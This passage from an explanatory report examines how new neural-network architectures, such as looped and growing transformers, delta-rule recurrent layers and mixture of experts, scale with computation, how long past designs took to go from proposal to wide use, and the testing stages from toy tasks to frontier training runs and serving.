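The other change is that the model grows during training. It starts relatively shallow. Between halfway and four-fifths of the way through, the program copies the middle layers, and the copies then learn separately. This saves computation early on, when the model is learning simple patterns and may not need all its layers.

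Chen and colleagues tuned each variant separately and compared it with a standard transformer. The gains were as follows, with the figures for the looped model worked out from their ratios:

| Variant | Gain at $10^{18}$ operations | Gain at $10^{20}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper and narrower transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Operator, with the middle block run twice (looped) | 1.10 | 1.26 |
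| Operator, with two separate middle blocks | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Operator, growing from two separate middle blocks to four | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Looping by itself contributed almost nothing. The looped model did about as well as one with only the boundary operator, and Chen and colleagues say that sharing weights isn't enough to improve the exponent. But growth also works in a looped model, by increasing the number of passes during training. That version had a gain of 1.36 at $10^{20}$ operations with no extra parameters.

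To check the extrapolation, they trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters on about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted. It scored 0.387 on CORE, a collection of language benchmarks, compared with an estimated 0.385 for GPT-3 13B, a 2020 OpenAI model that used about 19 times as much computation.

Most of that difference probably comes from the two models' different data and from improvements since 2020 in optimizers and other parts of the recipe, rather than from growth. Compared with the fitted curve for a standard transformer on the same data, the growing model gained only a factor of 1.8, which leaves a factor of about 10 for everything else. The 1.8 depends on extrapolating that curve, because Chen and colleagues didn't train a standard transformer at that size.

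They project a gain of 2.7 at $10^{25}$ operations. By the formula above, the growing model's exponent is then about 5 per cent higher than the standard transformer's. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's exponent was 39 per cent higher than the LSTM's.

#### Whether the two papers conflict

Liu and Gore predict that looping changes only coefficients, and Chen and colleagues likewise found no improvement in the exponent from looping alone. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) found in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* that more looping makes a model worse when total depth, model size and data are properly matched.

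The papers conflict over the general rule that architectural details do not change exponents. Chen and colleagues' series of models has a fixed ratio of width to depth, so Liu and Gore's formula predicts constant gains, apart from small corrections. Instead, the boundary operator's lead over a standard transformer more than doubled, from 12 to 25 per cent.

But Liu and Gore make their prediction only for changes that leave the three mechanisms intact, and the boundary operator may alter them, since it is supposed to change how layers contribute to the result. When Chen and colleagues increased only the width of their models, the operator's advantage stopped growing, which suggests that depth is responsible. Liu and Gore say that the depth term would fall as $1/\ell^3$ if successive layers carried out the steps of one smooth process rather than averaging out errors. With the best choice of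 shape, that would raise the exponent for computation from 0.167 to about 0.188. Growing a model during training breaks another assumption, since their formula describes a model of fixed size.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the gains will keep growing. Chen and colleagues' curves imply a gain of about 2.2 at $10^{23}$ operations. If the exponents are the same in the long run, the gain should level off, perhaps near the 1.8 that Chen and colleagues estimated for their largest model. Testing which is right would take well-tuned runs of both designs at around $10^{23}$ operations. Either way, the two designs would differ far less than LSTMs and transformers do.

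#### When the text runs out

Looping becomes much more useful when a model has to read the same text repeatedly. Chen and colleagues trained models on the same 100 million tokens ten times. Making the models larger eventually led them to memorise the text and perform worse, unless the team adjusted the training to prevent this. Extra loops add computation without adding parameters that could memorise the text. The best number of passes through the middle block rose from one when the team used little computation to about seven when it used the most. The looped models matched the larger models' best result with 2.2 times less computation.

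The dataset was tiny, and nobody knows whether the result holds for trillions of tokens. Still, the result shows that the value of an architecture can depend on which resources are scarce. A developer with plenty of fresh text has little reason to loop a model, while one with a small, specialised collection might gain more from looping than from making the model bigger.

### What a small trial can miss

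A design whose advantage grows with scale can look ordinary, or even bad, in a small trial. For example, a design might need 25 per cent more computation than a transformer at $10^{19}$ operations, a gain of 0.8, but have an exponent 10 per cent higher. A team that ranked designs at $10^{19}$ operations would reject it, even though it would draw level just above $10^{20}$ and reach a gain of about 3.5 at $10^{26}$.

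To test whether a design makes better use of extra computation, researchers can train each design at several sizes and compare the slopes as well as the losses. Schwethelm and colleagues recommend comparing the best loss each design can reach at a given budget, because the separate exponents for model size and data are hard to estimate precisely. But the slopes are sensitive to tuning. When Chen and colleagues gave the model with the boundary operator the standard transformer's settings, its loss at one small size rose by only 0.008, but the improvement in the exponent disappeared across the whole series. A team that reuses its old settings to make a comparison look fair may therefore miss an improvement in the slope.

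Small trials can also make a design look too good. The Evolved Transformer did slightly better than the ordinary Transformer at the smallest size Tay and colleagues tested, but worse at the largest. Developers therefore have good reason to distrust a single small result, whether good or bad, and that distrust favours the architecture they already know.

A very large difference in exponents would be hard to miss for long. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a terrible implementation would obviously beat an LSTM at today's budgets, because a 100-fold advantage would be enough even if a good implementation would have had a 1,000-fold one. This argument assumes that somebody tries the idea with a large enough budget. Small laboratories could keep getting disappointing results from a design that only a large company could recognise as an improvement.

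## How long past architectures took from proposal to wide use

AI methods have often taken years or decades to produce their first big success. The best-known attempt to measure these delays is *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 Edge essay by the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross. For six famous AI results, he calculated the ages of the main algorithm and dataset behind each one.

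| Result | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Recordings of newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
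| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's system plays Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | More than 50 games | 2 |

The averages are

$$\frac{10+14+17+20+25+23}{6} \approx 18.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3+6+0+1+4+2}{6} \approx 2.7$$

Wissner-Gross inferred that data might have been the limiting factor. He suggested that the algorithms for future breakthroughs are often already published, and that with the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might let machines write long creative works or pass standard exams within a few years. Machines did learn to do both, but they used the transformer, which appeared the year after his essay. In tests by Gundlach and colleagues, LSTMs needed far more computation than transformers to learn equally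 well from the same text, so data can't have been the only limiting factor.

The count also dates most of the algorithms from an early ancestor, but the datasets from the version used. GoogLeNet's architecture was new in 2014, and DeepMind had first described its Atari system in 2013. Giving those two algorithms ages of 0 and 2 years instead of 25 and 23 lowers the average from 18.2 years to 10.5. Some of the datasets also had to be recent, because nobody could do well on ImageNet before it existed. The 1994 result is a doubtful choice for "human-level" recognition of spontaneous speech, because Microsoft's researchers first reported matching people on recorded telephone calls in October 2016.

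The largest omission is hardware, which improved enormously during those 18 years. Souza, Geuna and Rodriguez (2024) argue that computing power was the main bottleneck at first, and that once it had eased, datasets allowed researchers to realise the potential of neural networks. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, however, attributes all four big breakthroughs in language models to new sources of data, and *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data.

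### Seven designs, stage by stage

The table below divides each architecture's life into the five stages, which gives more detail than a single age. The proposal is the first paper to describe the design in a recognisable form. For the older designs, the large run is the first prominent result near the maximum size that hardware then allowed. Diffusion is a training method rather than an architecture, but its history is similar enough to include.

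| Design | Proposal | Small test | Comparison with rivals | Large run | Wide use | Years from proposal to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation | 1989 | 1989 | 1995 | 2012 (AlexNet) | 2014 | 25 |
| LSTM | 1997 | 1997 | 2005 | 2014 (translation) | 2016 | 19 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 (GPT-2) | 2019 | 2 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 1991 | 2022 | 2020 (Google's GShard) | 2025 | 34 |
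| Looped transformer | 2018 | 2018 | 2026 | 2026 (GLM-5.4) | Not yet | 8 so far |
| Delta-rule recurrent layers, such as Gated DeltaNet | 2021 | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 (Kimi K3) | 2026, in open-weight models | 5 |
| Diffusion for images | 2015 | 2015 | 2021 | 2022 (DALL·E 2) | 2022 | 7 |

Some of these dates are judgement calls, especially in the comparison column, because few early comparisons matched data, budget and tuning effort. The six designs that reached wide use took 15 years on average, close to Wissner-Gross's figure of 18. But the individual lags range from two to 34 years, so the average is a poor predictor for any one design.

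The paper that proposed an architecture nearly always included the small test. Most of the delay came later, and the stages didn't always happen in order. Google trained a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters before anyone had carefully measured how the design scales. The transformer spread before comparisons had settled how good it was. In 2018 a Google team applied the transformer's training techniques to an LSTM translation system, which then scored slightly higher than the transformer.

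### What convolutional networks lacked

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere. LeCun built one at Bell Labs in the late 1980s to read handwritten digits on envelopes. Most researchers lost interest in neural networks in the mid-1990s, and few returned to convolutional networks until AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, blames the gap on slow computers, a shortage of large labelled datasets, the effort of writing neural-network software from scratch, and institutions that were reluctant to share their code.

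The shortage of computation alone would have ruled out AlexNet in the 1990s. Its training took five to six days on two graphics cards, each capable of more than a trillion operations a second. A typical research workstation of the 1990s managed about 10 million, so the same training would have taken

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}}{10^{7}} \times 5.5\ \text{days} \approx 1.1\ \text{million days}$$

or about 3,000 years. The contest also supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs, while LeCun's team had trained its 1989 network on 7,291 digits.

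In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to separate these causes by rebuilding the 1989 network. The original had trained for three days, and his laptop did the job in about 90 seconds. He then gave the network what researchers had learned since, and separately gave it more data:

| Version | Errors on test digits |
|---|---|
| 1989 network, rebuilt | 4.09% |
| With modern training techniques | 1.59% |
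| With about seven times as much data | 2.74% |
| With both | 1.25% |

Most of the techniques were small changes, such as a different loss function, a different optimizer, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Together they helped more than the extra data did, which suggests that data wasn't the only thing missing. They would also have lengthened the original training from three days to nearly 12. Karpathy thought further progress in 1989 would have required a bigger computer. The architecture needed little change, and a transformer of about the same size couldn't match it.

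This was a tiny network on an easy task, and Karpathy had to reconstruct the training data from a later collection because the original seems to be lost. But another result also suggests that hardware mattered. In 2010 a team in Switzerland set a record on handwritten digits with a standard kind of network and the old training method, using graphics chips that ran it up to 50 times faster. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the team, writes in his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) that such results seemed to show that using hardware better was more important than improving algorithms.

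Persuading researchers also took time. Convolutional networks were setting records on some image tasks before 2012, but LeCun says the computer vision community largely ignored them. One prominent sceptic told Geoffrey Hinton that convincing the field would take results on the datasets it used. AlexNet, built in Hinton's laboratory, provided those results in 2012, cutting the error rate on ImageNet from about 25 to 16 per cent. Its creators released their code, and within two years almost everyone in the field was using convolutional networks.

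### A training method, a simpler objective and a use

The LSTM solved a problem that Sepp Hochreiter had identified in 1991. A recurrent network learns by passing an error signal backwards through the sequence, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, only 0.003 per cent of the signal is left after 100 steps. The LSTM's memory passes the signal back with a factor of exactly 1, so it can learn to connect events a thousand steps apart.

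But the 1997 version had no forget gate, which arrived in 2000, and it still needed a convenient way to learn from speech. A transcript gives the words in a recording but doesn't mark when each sound begins. Connectionist temporal classification, a training method from 2006, removed the need to mark this by hand. At each moment, the network gives a probability to every letter and to a blank. The method then adds up the probabilities of all the output sequences $\pi$ that reduce to the correct text $y$ when repeated letters are merged and blanks removed:

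$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to y}\ \prod_t p_t(\pi_t)$$

Suppose a recording has two moments, the correct text is "a", and at each moment the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to "a" and 0.4 to the blank. The text could come from "a" twice, "a" then a blank, or a blank then "a", so its probability is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84. Training raises this total without anyone choosing the right alignment between the text and the recording.

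With this method, LSTMs beat hidden Markov models at spotting keywords in speech in 2007, won three handwriting contests in 2009 and set a record on a well-known speech recognition benchmark in 2013. Google switched its voice search to LSTMs in 2015 and began switching Google Translate in 2016. About half of the 19 years from proposal to wide use had passed before the training method existed.

Diffusion models needed a simpler training objective. The 2015 paper showed that a network could learn to turn noise into images, but rival methods made much better pictures. In 2020 researchers at Berkeley got good results by adding known noise to an image and training the network to predict that noise:

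$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon,\ t\right)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $a_t$ sets how much of the image remains at noise level $t$. Diffusion took five years to get from the first paper to this method and two more to reach commercial image generators.

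Mixture of experts spread slowly mainly because few developers had a use for it. In the 1991 version, every expert processed every input, so adding experts added computation. The 2017 version, which Shazeer and colleagues placed between LSTM layers, ran only a few experts for each input. It also penalised the gating network for sending too much work to the same few experts, which would otherwise get most of the training and be chosen even more often. This design is most useful to developers who want more parameters than they have the compute to run on every token, and few were in that position before the 2020s. Of the 93 models from 2026 in Raschka's gallery, 71 use mixture of experts, including every one with more than 33 billion parameters.

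The transformer, introduced in 2017, faced fewer obstacles because it suited existing chips and text was plentiful. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up. That is true of the first three years, as GPT-3, in 2020, used about 14,000 times as much computation as the largest model in the 2017 paper. But ChatGPT came two and a half years after GPT-3, and OpenAI spent part of that time learning to train models on human feedback and turning them into a product.

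### One history, many lags

The history of convolutional networks can yield almost any lag, depending on the stages one picks:

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Use by nearly everyone in computer vision, 2014 | 2 years |
| First version on a graphics chip, 2006 | AlexNet, 2012 | 6 years |
| Bell Labs' digit reader, 1989 | Wide use for reading documents at AT&T, mid-1990s | About 6 years |
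| Bell Labs' digit reader, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | 23 years |
| Fukushima's Neocognitron, 1979 | Use by nearly everyone in computer vision, 2014 | 35 years |

By the late 1990s, LeCun's system, which used a convolutional network, was reading between 10 and 20 per cent of all bank cheques in the United States. Banks were using the technology routinely about a decade after it was proposed, but vision researchers did not widely adopt it until 2012.

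The proposal date is just as debatable. LeCun says he developed the first convolutional network in late 1988. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, credits the basic architecture to Kunihiko Fukushima, whose Neocognitron of 1979 had the same alternating layers but didn't learn by backpropagation, the method that calculates how each weight contributed to the error. Schmidhuber also traces a relative of the transformer to his own work of 1991 and the roots of diffusion to physics from before 2000. If delta-rule layers descend from that 1991 work, their lag is 35 years instead of five. Schmidhuber co-invented the LSTM and acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest, but early dates like these are often defensible.

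Backpropagation's start date is especially open to interpretation. Seppo Linnainmaa published the method in 1970 without mentioning neural networks, Paul Werbos proposed it for them in the early 1980s, and Hinton and two colleagues made it popular in 1986. Schmidhuber counts four decades from 1970 until researchers widely accepted it for deep networks. In a reply reported by Synced (2020), Hinton agreed that others had invented the method first but claimed to have clearly demonstrated that it could learn interesting internal representations. One could therefore count 16 years from Linnainmaa's publication to the 1986 paper, or 24 years from that paper to wide acceptance around 2010.

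The right starting date depends on what one wants to know. For a design that already works well at small scale, the relevant date is when earlier designs reached that stage, which gives shorter lags. For a new design, an earlier date is more appropriate because nobody knows yet whether the design is complete. In 1991, for example, nobody could have known that mixture of experts would become important only after someone made it sparse.

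### The designs that never arrived

Wissner-Gross chose his cases from "the most publicized AI advances", and the seven designs above are also mostly famous successes. This kind of selection can affect how fast progress appears. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that programs for a standard logic problem improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year in regular competitions, while surveys using problems chosen after the fact showed significantly faster progress. Grace therefore advises relying on assessments planned before the results were known.

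Measuring the lag from proposal to wide use would mean listing the promising designs of a given year and following all of them. Many would not have reached wide use. Capsule networks drew great interest in 2017 and still have no large-scale use. The forms of attention that researchers proposed around 2020 to reduce computation, such as the Performer, mostly disappeared.

There is a simple way to include designs that are still waiting. If a design has the same chance of breaking through each year, the best estimate of the average lag is

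$$\hat\mu = \frac{\text{total years that all the designs have waited}}{\text{number that reached wide use}}$$

The transformer took two years to go from proposal to wide use, and delta-rule layers took five, for an average of 3.5 years. That average leaves out designs that haven't reached wide use, such as looped transformers, at eight years so far, and capsule networks, at nine. Including them brings the total to 24 years, and dividing that by the two designs that did reach wide use gives an estimate of 12 years. Four hand-picked designs can't establish the true figure, but they show how strongly the estimate depends on counting the designs that haven't succeeded.

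A list of famous breakthroughs may contain too many long lags as well as too few failures, and these two biases distort the record in opposite directions. People are more likely to remember an idea that succeeded after 30 years of neglect than a modest improvement that every developer adopted within six months.

### Whether lags have shortened since 2017

The lags of recent successes look much shorter than the old ones, but they would look shorter even if nothing had changed. A design from 2017 that has already succeeded can't have taken more than nine years. Suppose the true average were still 18 years, with the same chance of success each year. About 39 per cent of the designs from nine years ago would have succeeded by now, and their average lag would be

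$$18 - \frac{9\,e^{-1/2}}{1-e^{-1/2}} \approx 4.1\ \text{years}$$

The transformer and delta-rule layers took an average of 3.5 years to reach wide use, which fits that pattern almost exactly. These two cases alone are not evidence that adoption has sped up.

The dates of individual changes are more informative. Here are some that reached a model with at least 70 billion parameters:

| Change | Kind | Proposed | First model of that size | Lag |
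|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | Component | May 2023 | Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | 2 months |
| Constrained hyper-connections | Component | December 2025 | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | 4 months |
| Mamba layers | Backbone | December 2023 | Jamba 1.5 Large, August 2024 | 8 months |
| Delta-rule layers | Backbone | February 2021 | Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | 4 years 7 months |
| Looped transformer | Backbone | July 2018 | GLM-5.4, November 2026 | 8 years 4 months |

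Components now spread quickly. Hyper-connections replace a transformer's single running total with several, usually four, and learn how to mix them. DeepSeek's constrained version limits the mixing to keep training stable. In Raschka's gallery, versions of it appear in models from Motif in July, Z.ai in August and Baidu in November. DeepSeek's sparse attention, which picks out the 2,048 most relevant tokens, was adopted more widely. DeepSeek introduced it in September 2025, Z.ai used it in a 744-billion-parameter model in February 2026, and Tencent, Mistral, Moonshot and Baidu had adopted it or a variant by November.

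Components began to spread quickly before 2017. Batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, appeared in February 2015, and the network that won the ImageNet contest that December used it. By contrast, Fukushima introduced the rectified linear unit, which sets negative numbers to zero, in 1969, but it became standard only around 2012. Adoption seems to have sped up with cheap graphics chips and shared software, which made a new component easy to try. LeCun gives open-source libraries much of the credit for the revival of neural networks, because they included the engineering tricks that others needed to repeat a result.

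The evidence on backbones is mixed. Mamba was used in a very large model within eight months of being proposed, faster than the transformer was, though it builds on a line of work from at least 2021. Delta-rule layers are now in 15 of the 93 models from 2026. Those 15 come from five developers, not counting companies that adapted someone else's model. Delta-rule layers took much longer to be adopted, partly because nobody had an efficient way to train them on parallel chips until 2024, whereas Mamba came with fast code for graphics chips from the start.

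The looped transformer already ran on 2018 chips, but developers had little reason to use it while new training text was plentiful and adding ordinary layers worked well. Better hardware and faster tests can speed up adoption of a design that is hard to train or evaluate, but they help much less when developers don't yet need the design.

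## The steps from a design to a validated result, and how long each takes

The lags in an architecture's history include years when hardly anyone was working on it. Testing can take much less time, but a design can fail at any step for reasons that earlier tests couldn't reveal.

### Toy tasks and fast code

Researchers usually begin with a task that isolates one ability. In associative recall, for example, a network reads a list of pairs, such as letters matched with numbers, and then must give the number paired with a particular letter. Adding pairs until the network fails shows how much its memory can hold. Such tests take very little compute. Training a million-parameter network on 100 million tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{14}$ operations, which a modern chip working at full speed could do in seconds. But a network can do well on a toy task and still be poor at predicting ordinary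 text.

Larger tests need code that runs the design efficiently on graphics chips, and work on DeltaNet, a recurrent layer, stalled for lack of it. In 2021, Imanol Schlag and colleagues showed that DeltaNet did well on artificial tasks and in small language and translation models. But their training code handled one token at a time, and *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that it wasn't clear how to train larger models with DeltaNet.

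Yang and colleagues split the text into chunks, usually of 64 or 128 tokens. The memory still passes from chunk to chunk in order, but the chip processes the tokens within a chunk together. A text of 4,096 tokens then takes 64 steps in sequence instead of 4,096. The difficulty was storage. DeltaNet multiplies its memory by a new erase matrix at every token, and with keys of 128 numbers, keeping the running product of those matrices would take 16,384 numbers per token. An old result from numerical linear algebra avoids this:

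$$\prod_{i=1}^{r}\left(I - \beta_i k_i k_i^{\top}\right) = I - \sum_{i=1}^{r} w_i k_i^{\top}$$

Here $k_i$ is the key of token $i$, $\beta_i$ sets how much to erase, and $w_i$ is a list of 128 numbers that the chip can calculate from the keys. Storing the product now takes only one extra list per token. The design stayed the same, but a university team could now train a DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The model beat Mamba.

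### Small models and equal tuning

With fast code, developers can train a series of increasingly large language models. *Inside Kimi Linear*, a post on the blog Baobao Algorithm Notes, describes how Moonshot did this for Kimi Linear, a hybrid it released in October 2025. The team started with about a billion active parameters and moved up a size only when benchmark scores improved. If each model takes ten times as much computation as the one below it, all the smaller models together take only about 11 per cent as much as the largest.

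Many promising changes fail at this stage. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google, 2021) rebuilt more than 40 published modifications in one codebase and tested them in models with about 220 million parameters. Roughly five gave a meaningful improvement. The others may have needed different settings, so the team tried 25 configurations of the looped transformer from 2018. It still did worse with 23 of them.

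In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with mostly newer ideas and larger models. They tested 19 modifications against an unmodified transformer, training each model on about 23 billion tokens. Training took about 16 hours on eight chips for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and about three days on sixteen chips for one with three billion.

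They also measured how much luck affects the scores. Three training runs of the same baseline, with different random seeds, gave average benchmark scores with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, so a gain of less than half a point could easily be chance. Testing many changes at once makes this worse. With 19 useless modifications and a 5 per cent false-positive rate for each, the chance of at least one apparent success would be

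$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 0.62$$

Zhao and colleagues therefore set a much stricter threshold. Only two modifications, Softpick and HybridNorm, cleared it at 1.2 billion parameters.

| Modification | What it changes | Change in score at 1.2 billion parameters | Change at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to exactly zero | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | Normalises at different points in the layer | +0.7 | Training failed |
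| QK-Norm | Normalises queries and keys | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Attention Residuals | Lets layers draw selectively on earlier layers | −6.1 | −6.7 |
| Sigmoid attention | Replaces softmax | −16.1 | −18.0 |

HybridNorm's training collapsed at three billion parameters with all three seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. A small test wouldn't have revealed this. Loss can also be a poor guide to accuracy. Sigmoid attention's loss was only 2.4 per cent above the baseline's, but its accuracy was far worse.

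The paper's title is a little too pessimistic. Seven modifications that had looked at least slightly positive in the smaller models also completed training in the larger ones, and all seven beat the baseline there by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The larger baseline was trained only once, but the gains are large compared with the variation between seeds at the smaller size. Attention Residuals give a stronger reason to doubt the title, because they did badly at both sizes, yet Moonshot used them in Kimi K3. Zhao and colleagues tested one version of the idea and gave every design the same settings, so they can't rule out that it works with other settings or in much larger models.

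A fairer comparison would search equally thoroughly for good settings for the old and new designs. Trying five learning rates with each of three batch sizes takes 15 runs per design, or 30 in total. If each run takes 16 hours on an eight-chip machine, one machine would need 20 days to finish them all, but 30 machines could do it in 16 hours.

### Billions of parameters

At the next stage, developers compare full-sized models, though not yet the largest they could train. *Kimi Linear* compares a hybrid with a full-attention model. Each has 48 billion parameters, about three billion of them active, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations by the $6ND$ rule. The hybrid matched or beat full attention on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute's later comparison, Olmo Hybrid, used about ten times as much computation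 per model.

The training time depends on the computation $C$, the number of chips $n$ and the useful operations $s$ that each chip completes per second:

$$\text{days} = \frac{C}{86{,}400 \times n \times s}$$

Suppose $s$ is $4 \times 10^{14}$, about 40 per cent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. With 512 chips, training a model the size of the one in Kimi Linear's test would take about a day and a half, and training one the size of Olmo Hybrid about two weeks. A developer with enough chips can train the two models in a comparison at the same time.

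Real training runs go less smoothly. Kimi Linear's was often interrupted, according to Baobao Algorithm Notes, and staff in China and the San Francisco Bay Area had to monitor it by hand. The team also switched two sets of numbers from a 16-bit to a 32-bit format partway through. Recurrent layers can be sensitive to numerical precision because they reuse the same memory at every token. For example, a common 16-bit format rounds a decay rate of 0.999 to 1. After 1,000 tokens, the correct rate would leave 37 per cent of the original memory, while the rounded rate would leave all of it.

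A frontier run then tests the design at full size. Moonshot's previous flagship, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), had 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If Kimi K3 used the same amount of text, its 104 billion active parameters would require about $10^{25}$ operations. That would take 10,000 of the chips in the example about a month. A run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations would take 100,000 of them about five months.

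Epoch AI found that training runs for notable models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.2 a year since 2010. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, partly because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods and overtake them. If past trends continue, frontier runs would reach that limit around 2027. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* disputes Epoch AI's model of how developers choose a run's length, although most of the model's upper limits are consistent with past runs.

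OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest covered scaling experiments, generating data, basic research and other work. This is an estimate for one company in one year, but it suggests that large developers can easily afford to test new designs. Training two comparison models, each with 1 per cent of the computation of a $500 million run, would cost $10 million in total. They would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of wasting the large run by two percentage points.

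### Reasoning, tools and service

A pretrained model needs further training before anyone can judge how well it reasons or uses tools. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another adjusts its weights. If the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, the adjustments can go wrong. An unfamiliar architecture makes such mismatches more likely because both programs need new code. This training is also a large undertaking. Kimi K3's training used 51 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers in which a model can safely run programs), according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

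Finally, the model has to be cheap enough to serve to customers. Many requests begin with text the server has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. An attention layer stores separate keys and values for every token, so a server can keep those for the first 6,000 tokens of a 10,000-token text and discard the rest. A recurrent layer overwrites its memory as it processes text, so the server can't recover the memory at token 6,000 from the memory at token 10,000 and has to save copies along the way.

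Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives an idea of what this is worth. The company charges $3.00 per million input tokens, but only $0.30 for those it can reuse. In coding work it can reuse more than 90 per cent, which brings the average price down to

$$0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 3.00 = \$0.57$$

Serving Kimi Linear's layers at full scale, in Kimi K3, took more work than their developers had suggested when they presented them as drop-in replacements that required no change to caching or scheduling. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving software SGLang, reports that K3 breaks with convention "in almost every place a serving stack has assumptions". Its engineers, working with Moonshot and Nvidia, had to rebuild caching, scheduling and memory management, although some of that work was for K3's other new parts. They had it ready on the day Moonshot released the weights.

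### From DeltaNet to Kimi K3

The history of DeltaNet shows how long these steps took in one case:

| Date | Step | Months since the previous step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | DeltaNet proposed, with toy tasks and small models | – | 0 |
| June 2024 | Parallel training algorithm; test at 1.3 billion parameters | 40 | 40 |
| December 2024 | Gated DeltaNet, which adds decay | 6 | 46 |
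| September 2025 | Qwen3-Next, Alibaba's 80-billion-parameter hybrid | 9 | 55 |
| October 2025 | Kimi Linear, with a controlled comparison | 1 | 56 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters | 9 | 65 |

More than three-fifths of the time passed before anyone published an efficient way to train DeltaNet. The main mathematical result was already decades old, so the delay was probably due more to a shortage of people who both cared about the design and knew how to program chips for it. Songlin Yang and Yu Zhang, who helped develop the parallel algorithm, wrote the software library that made it available, and both later worked on Kimi Linear. A controlled comparison came 16 months after the algorithm was published, and Kimi K3 came 25 months after it was published.

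Publication dates can make some steps look faster than they were. Moonshot published its paper on Attention Residuals in March 2026 and released Kimi K3, which uses them, four months later. It could hardly have done all the testing, pretraining and further training in four months, so it must have done much of that work before publishing the paper. Work on K3 may also have begun before Kimi Linear was published, nine months before K3's release. Olmo Hybrid appeared only three months before K3, probably too late to influence Moonshot's choice of design.

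Kimi K3 also differs from the model in the controlled comparison in that its recurrent layers include a lower bound on the decay, as Diogenes describes in research notes also called *Kimi K3*. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 turns computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, but in its technical report (2026) it credits the new attention layers, Attention Residuals, a sparser mixture of experts and better training and data together. The figure therefore doesn't show how much the recurrent layers contributed.

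### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, went in the opposite direction. In January 2025, *MiniMax-01* introduced a hybrid with 456 billion parameters, made mostly of recurrent layers called Lightning Attention. The company then built a reasoning model, M1, on the same design. In October 2025 it released M2, with 230 billion parameters and full attention in every layer.

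Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (MiniMax, 2025). In small models, the hybrid had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, but larger versions were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information to reach an answer. MiniMax devised a test for this weakness that needed less compute and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. When the post was published, MiniMax had not yet run the experiments to find out whether the result would hold in still larger models.

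M1 had also had serious numerical-precision problems during reinforcement learning. Software for recurrent layers was immature, and the company still needed good ways to reuse stored text, save the memory in a low-precision format and draft several tokens ahead. Experiments were hard to trust because a change in the training data could reverse their results.

For M2, MiniMax tried sliding-window attention instead, in which some layers see only nearby tokens. It took a full-attention model and continued its training with various mixtures of full and windowed attention, for up to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the results for one such hybrid:

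| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
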